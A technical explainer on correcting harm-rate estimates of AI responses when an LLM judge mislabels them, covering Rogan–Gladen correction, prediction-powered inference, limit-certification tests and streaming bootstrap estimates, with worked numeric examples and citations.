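A correctly weighted sample still gives the wrong harm rate if the judge mislabels the responses in it. Let the sensitivity r be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and let the false-positive rate f be the share of harmless responses that it flags. Harmful responses make up a share p of the stream and harmless ones a share 1 − p, so the measured rate is

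g = rp + f(1 − p)

Suppose that 0.1% of responses are harmful, and that the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million responses, it flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so the flagged rate is 0.19%. The normal formula and the bootstrap both give a 95% interval of 0.181% to 0.198%, which excludes the true rate of 0.1%.

As data accumulate, the interval becomes less likely to contain the true rate of 0.1%, because it narrows around the measured rate of 0.19%. With 10,000 responses, it contains the true rate about 47% of the time. With 100,000, it almost never does. False flags also make improvements look smaller. If the true rate halves to 0.05%, the measured rate falls by only 24%, to 0.145%.

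### Why false positives matter most for rare harms

Dobi and colleagues analyse this problem for Pinterest's daily estimates. Relative to the true rate, the error is

(g − p)/p = f/p − (1 − r + f)

Missed harmful responses can lower the measured rate by at most 100%, and here they lower it by 10%. The term f/p grows without limit as p falls. In this example it is 1, which adds 100%, so the total error is +90%. With the same f/p, a judge that missed half the harmful responses would still overstate the rate by 50%. For a harm with a true rate of 0.001%, the judge in the example would report a rate about 100 times too high.

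False positives and false negatives cancel when p = f/(1 − r + f), which is 0.99% for this judge. A judge can therefore have a small overall bias and still make many errors. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which together changed the measured rate by only 4 percentage points.

Pinterest tunes its judge's prompts to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity acceptable. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate because correcting it adds uncertainty. Estimating a small false-positive rate f takes many human-checked harmless items. Pinterest corrects the published rate once the estimated f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or once the gap between judge and human labels approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. In the running example, f is 53% of the measured rate, so Pinterest's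 rule would require a correction.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen solved the equation for g in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

p̂ = (ĝ − f̂)/(r̂ − f̂)

With the exact r and f, the estimated rate in the example is (0.19% − 0.1%)/0.899 = 0.1%, and the 95% interval is 1,000 ± 95 harmful responses in a million, compared with ± 62 for a perfect judge.

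In practice, the developer has to estimate r and f from a validation sample that humans have labelled as well. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance:

Var(p̂) ≈ [g(1 − g)/n + p² × r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀]/(r − f)²

Here n is the number of judge labels, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the validation sample. In their simulations, with 1,000 judge labels and 200 human labels, intervals built this way had close to 95% coverage at every true rate tried, while uncorrected intervals had almost no coverage at most of those rates.

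Suppose humans label a separate random sample of 10,000 responses. They find 10 harmful ones, of which the judge flagged 9, and 9,990 harmless ones, of which it flagged 10. The standard error of p̂ is 0.037 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.027% to 0.173%. About 90% of the variance comes from f̂, 8% from r̂ and only 2% from the million judge labels, so more judge labels would hardly narrow the interval.

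The correction can also produce a negative estimate of the harm rate. With 1,000 human labels instead of 10,000, this would happen about 26% of the time, because two false positives are enough to put f̂ above ĝ. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because the judge's specificity, 1 − f, was estimated from three labels. The formula also cannot recover any defects when the judge flags nothing, as happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026) with a production judge on a batch where humans confirmed 23 defects.

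### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many machine predictions with a few true labels without assuming anything about how the predictions go wrong. For a harm rate, the developer takes the judge's rate on the large sample and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the validation sample. A refinement, *PPI++* (2023), multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

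p̂ = (human rate in validation sample) + λ × (judge's rate in large sample − judge's rate in validation sample)

Setting λ = 0 gives the human estimate, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. The best λ in the example is 0.47, close to the share of flags that are correct.

The variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, allow a comparison on the same data:

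| Method | Standard error, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels, uncorrected | 0.004 | 0.181% to 0.198% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.037 | 0.027% to 0.173% |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.033 | 0.034% to 0.166% |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.47 | 0.024 | 0.053% to 0.147% |
| Human labels only | 0.032 | 0.038% to 0.162% |

Two of the three corrected estimates that use the million judge labels are worse than the estimate from the 10,000 human labels alone. With the best λ, the judge labels help only as much as about 7,300 more human labels would. All the corrected intervals depend on about twenty informative human labels, so the normal approximation behind them is rough.

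Chen and colleagues prove that this ordering of the three corrections holds in large samples for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. They also tested the methods on human preferences between pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the human labels for validation. Nominal 90% intervals from PPI++ contained the true value close to 90% of the time and were about 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true value, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is most of the range from 0 to 1.

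### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

A developer may only need to show that the harm rate is below an agreed limit c. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test this using judge labels. If the true harm rate were c, the expected rate in the judge's labels would be f + (r − f)c. The model passes if the observed rate is below this value minus a margin for sampling error in the observed rate, r̂ and f̂.

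The experiments compared this test with human labels alone, with prediction-powered tests, and with an "oracle" version given the exact values of r and f. The data were toxic comments, hate speech and responses from the language model Alpaca-7B to safety prompts. All the tests kept wrongful passes at about the intended 5%. When the judge was good, the judge-based test passed more of the acceptable models than human labels alone, but prediction-powered tests usually did better still. The oracle did better than all of them, so an imperfect judge weakens the test largely because its error rates aren't known exactly.

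For large samples, Feng and colleagues prove that their test is more powerful than human labels alone exactly when

(r − f)² > [c² × r(1 − r)/p + (1 − c)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − p)]/(p(1 − p))

For a rare harm with a rate close to the limit, this condition simplifies to roughly f < p × r(2r − 1). At p = 0.1% and r = 0.9, f would have to be below 0.072%, so the judge in the example fails the condition. If the limit is 0.2%, the model would pass about 78% of the time using the judge's million labels together with the 10,000 human ones, compared with 80% using the human labels alone.

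The guarantee against wrongful passes is also weak here because it allows an extra error of order 1/√m₁. With ten harmful validation responses, 1/√m₁ is 0.32, which must still be multiplied by an unknown constant. Feng and colleagues say their normal approximations may be less accurate when failures are rare, and they suggest Clopper–Pearson limits as a possible remedy.

### Restricting the judge's error rates

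Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate p, r and f together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed human and judge labels most probable. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this also uses the human labels as direct evidence about p. In large samples it matches PPI++, and its variance is that of human labels alone times

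1 − (share of responses with judge labels only) × ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels. The method thus beats human labels alone whenever the judge is informative at all. In the example ρ² is 0.43, and the variance falls by 42%.

To reduce the variance further, Shen and colleagues restrict r and f to 75% credible intervals computed from the validation sample. If a developer could fix both at their true values, the standard error in the example would fall from 0.024 to 0.005 points. If the values are wrong, more data cannot remove the resulting bias, and an estimate from human labels alone eventually becomes more accurate. For rare harms, nearly all of this risk comes from errors in f. Setting f too high by 0.01 percentage points lowers the estimated harm rate by about 11% of its value, as much as setting r too high by 10 percentage points.

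On the toxic comments and the Alpaca-7B responses, the restrictions lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence lowered it by up to 23% on the comments and over 30% on the responses, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. These gains in accuracy don't show whether the method's confidence intervals have the right coverage. The theory also treats the restrictions as fixed, but the method bases them on intervals derived from the same human labels it then uses for estimation. With the example's ten false positives, the interval for f would run from about 0.07% to 0.15%, which is too wide to estimate a harm rate of 0.1% precisely.

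### Updating the rate and the error rates together

A developer can do all this in one pass by sending a random 1% of live responses to human reviewers. The Rogan–Gladen estimate uses six counts: all responses, all flags, and, among the reviewed responses, the harmful ones, the harmless ones, and the flags in each group. Each bootstrap replicate has its own version of these counts, in which each response adds that replicate's random weight for it instead of 1. The developer computes ĝ, r̂, f̂ and p̂ separately for each replicate, so the spread of p̂ includes the uncertainty about the judge.

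*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses an offline version of this bootstrap. Each of the 10,000 rounds resamples the study's 82 papers, redraws the judge's sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94) from binomial distributions, and applies the correction. When the validation sample is separate from the main sample, as in this study, the bootstrap has to resample the two independently.

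Prediction-powered inference fits a stream even better, because Chen and colleagues write their most efficient estimator as an average of one score per response. A version with a fixed λ is

Z_k = λJ_k + (I_k/π_k)(X_k − λJ_k)

where J_k is the judge's label, X_k is the human label, I_k is 1 if a human reviews the response and 0 if not, and π_k is the probability of review. The developer can put Z_k into the recursion for the plain rate and bootstrap it as usual. With λ = 0.47 and π_k = 1%, an unreviewed flag counts as 0.47, a confirmed flag as about 53, a false flag as about −47 and a harmful response that the judge missed as 100. The bootstrap standard error is then about 240 in a million, the same 0.024 points as in the table.

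The probability of review may depend on the judge's label. If humans review all of the roughly 1,900 flagged responses and 8,100 of the others, the standard error falls to about 0.012 percentage points. There is a 44% chance that reviewers find no harmful response among the 8,100. In that case, the normal interval is far too narrow, and adding exact limits for the two groups gives an interval of about 0.08% to 0.15%.

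### When the judge or the traffic changes

If the human labels are right and reviewers sample live traffic with known probabilities, Z_k equals the current harm rate on average, whatever the judge's error rates. A bad judge or an outdated λ only widens the interval. These guarantees do not hold when the developer reuses an old validation sample.

If an update raises the judge's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the measured rate rises to 0.29%, and a Rogan–Gladen correction that still uses f = 0.1% gives a harm rate of 0.21%, although the monitored model has not changed. Dobi and colleagues pin the judge's version where possible and test every new version. On one of their expert-labelled test sets, the sensitivity of individual frontier models ranged from 14 points below that of a single human reviewer to 4 points above. A developer can test a new judge on the old human-labelled responses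 without paying for new labels, but this requires keeping those conversations, which partly defeats the purpose of deleting the logs.

Error rates can also change while the judge stays the same. If the judge wrongly flags 8% of borderline but harmless responses and 0.02% of other harmless ones, its false-positive rate f rises from 0.1% to 0.18% when the borderline share of harmless responses rises from 1% to 2%. A correction that still used f = 0.1% would turn this shift in traffic into an apparent harm rate of 0.19%. Dobi and colleagues draw their validation items from the daily sample with its known probabilities because a convenience sample can contain a different share of difficult items.

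Lee and colleagues show that if the harm rate changes but r and f do not, the Rogan–Gladen correction stays correct with an old validation sample, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. If the true rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, Rogan–Gladen would give 0.3%, but PPI++ with the old sample and λ = 0.47 would give only about 0.18%.

Reusing a judge's error rates from one model to evaluate another can reverse a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions, where the first was truly 4.8 points more accurate. The judge graded the second model's answers much more accurately than the first's, so correcting both scores with shared error rates put the first model 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). Fiedler recommends estimating r − f separately for each model and reporting the difference with its own interval.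 A clear difference is a warning against sharing error rates, but an interval that includes zero does not guarantee that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals included zero, yet the shared correction still found a clear gap between two almost equally accurate models.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and the equation for g applies to them too. If they wrongly call 0.05% of harmless responses harmful, every method that treats their labels as correct will estimate a true rate of 0.1% as about 0.15%. Pinterest therefore checks its judge against the majority vote of three reviewers. Reviewers should also label responses without seeing the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* notes that its labelling form displayed the verdict and so drew people towards it.
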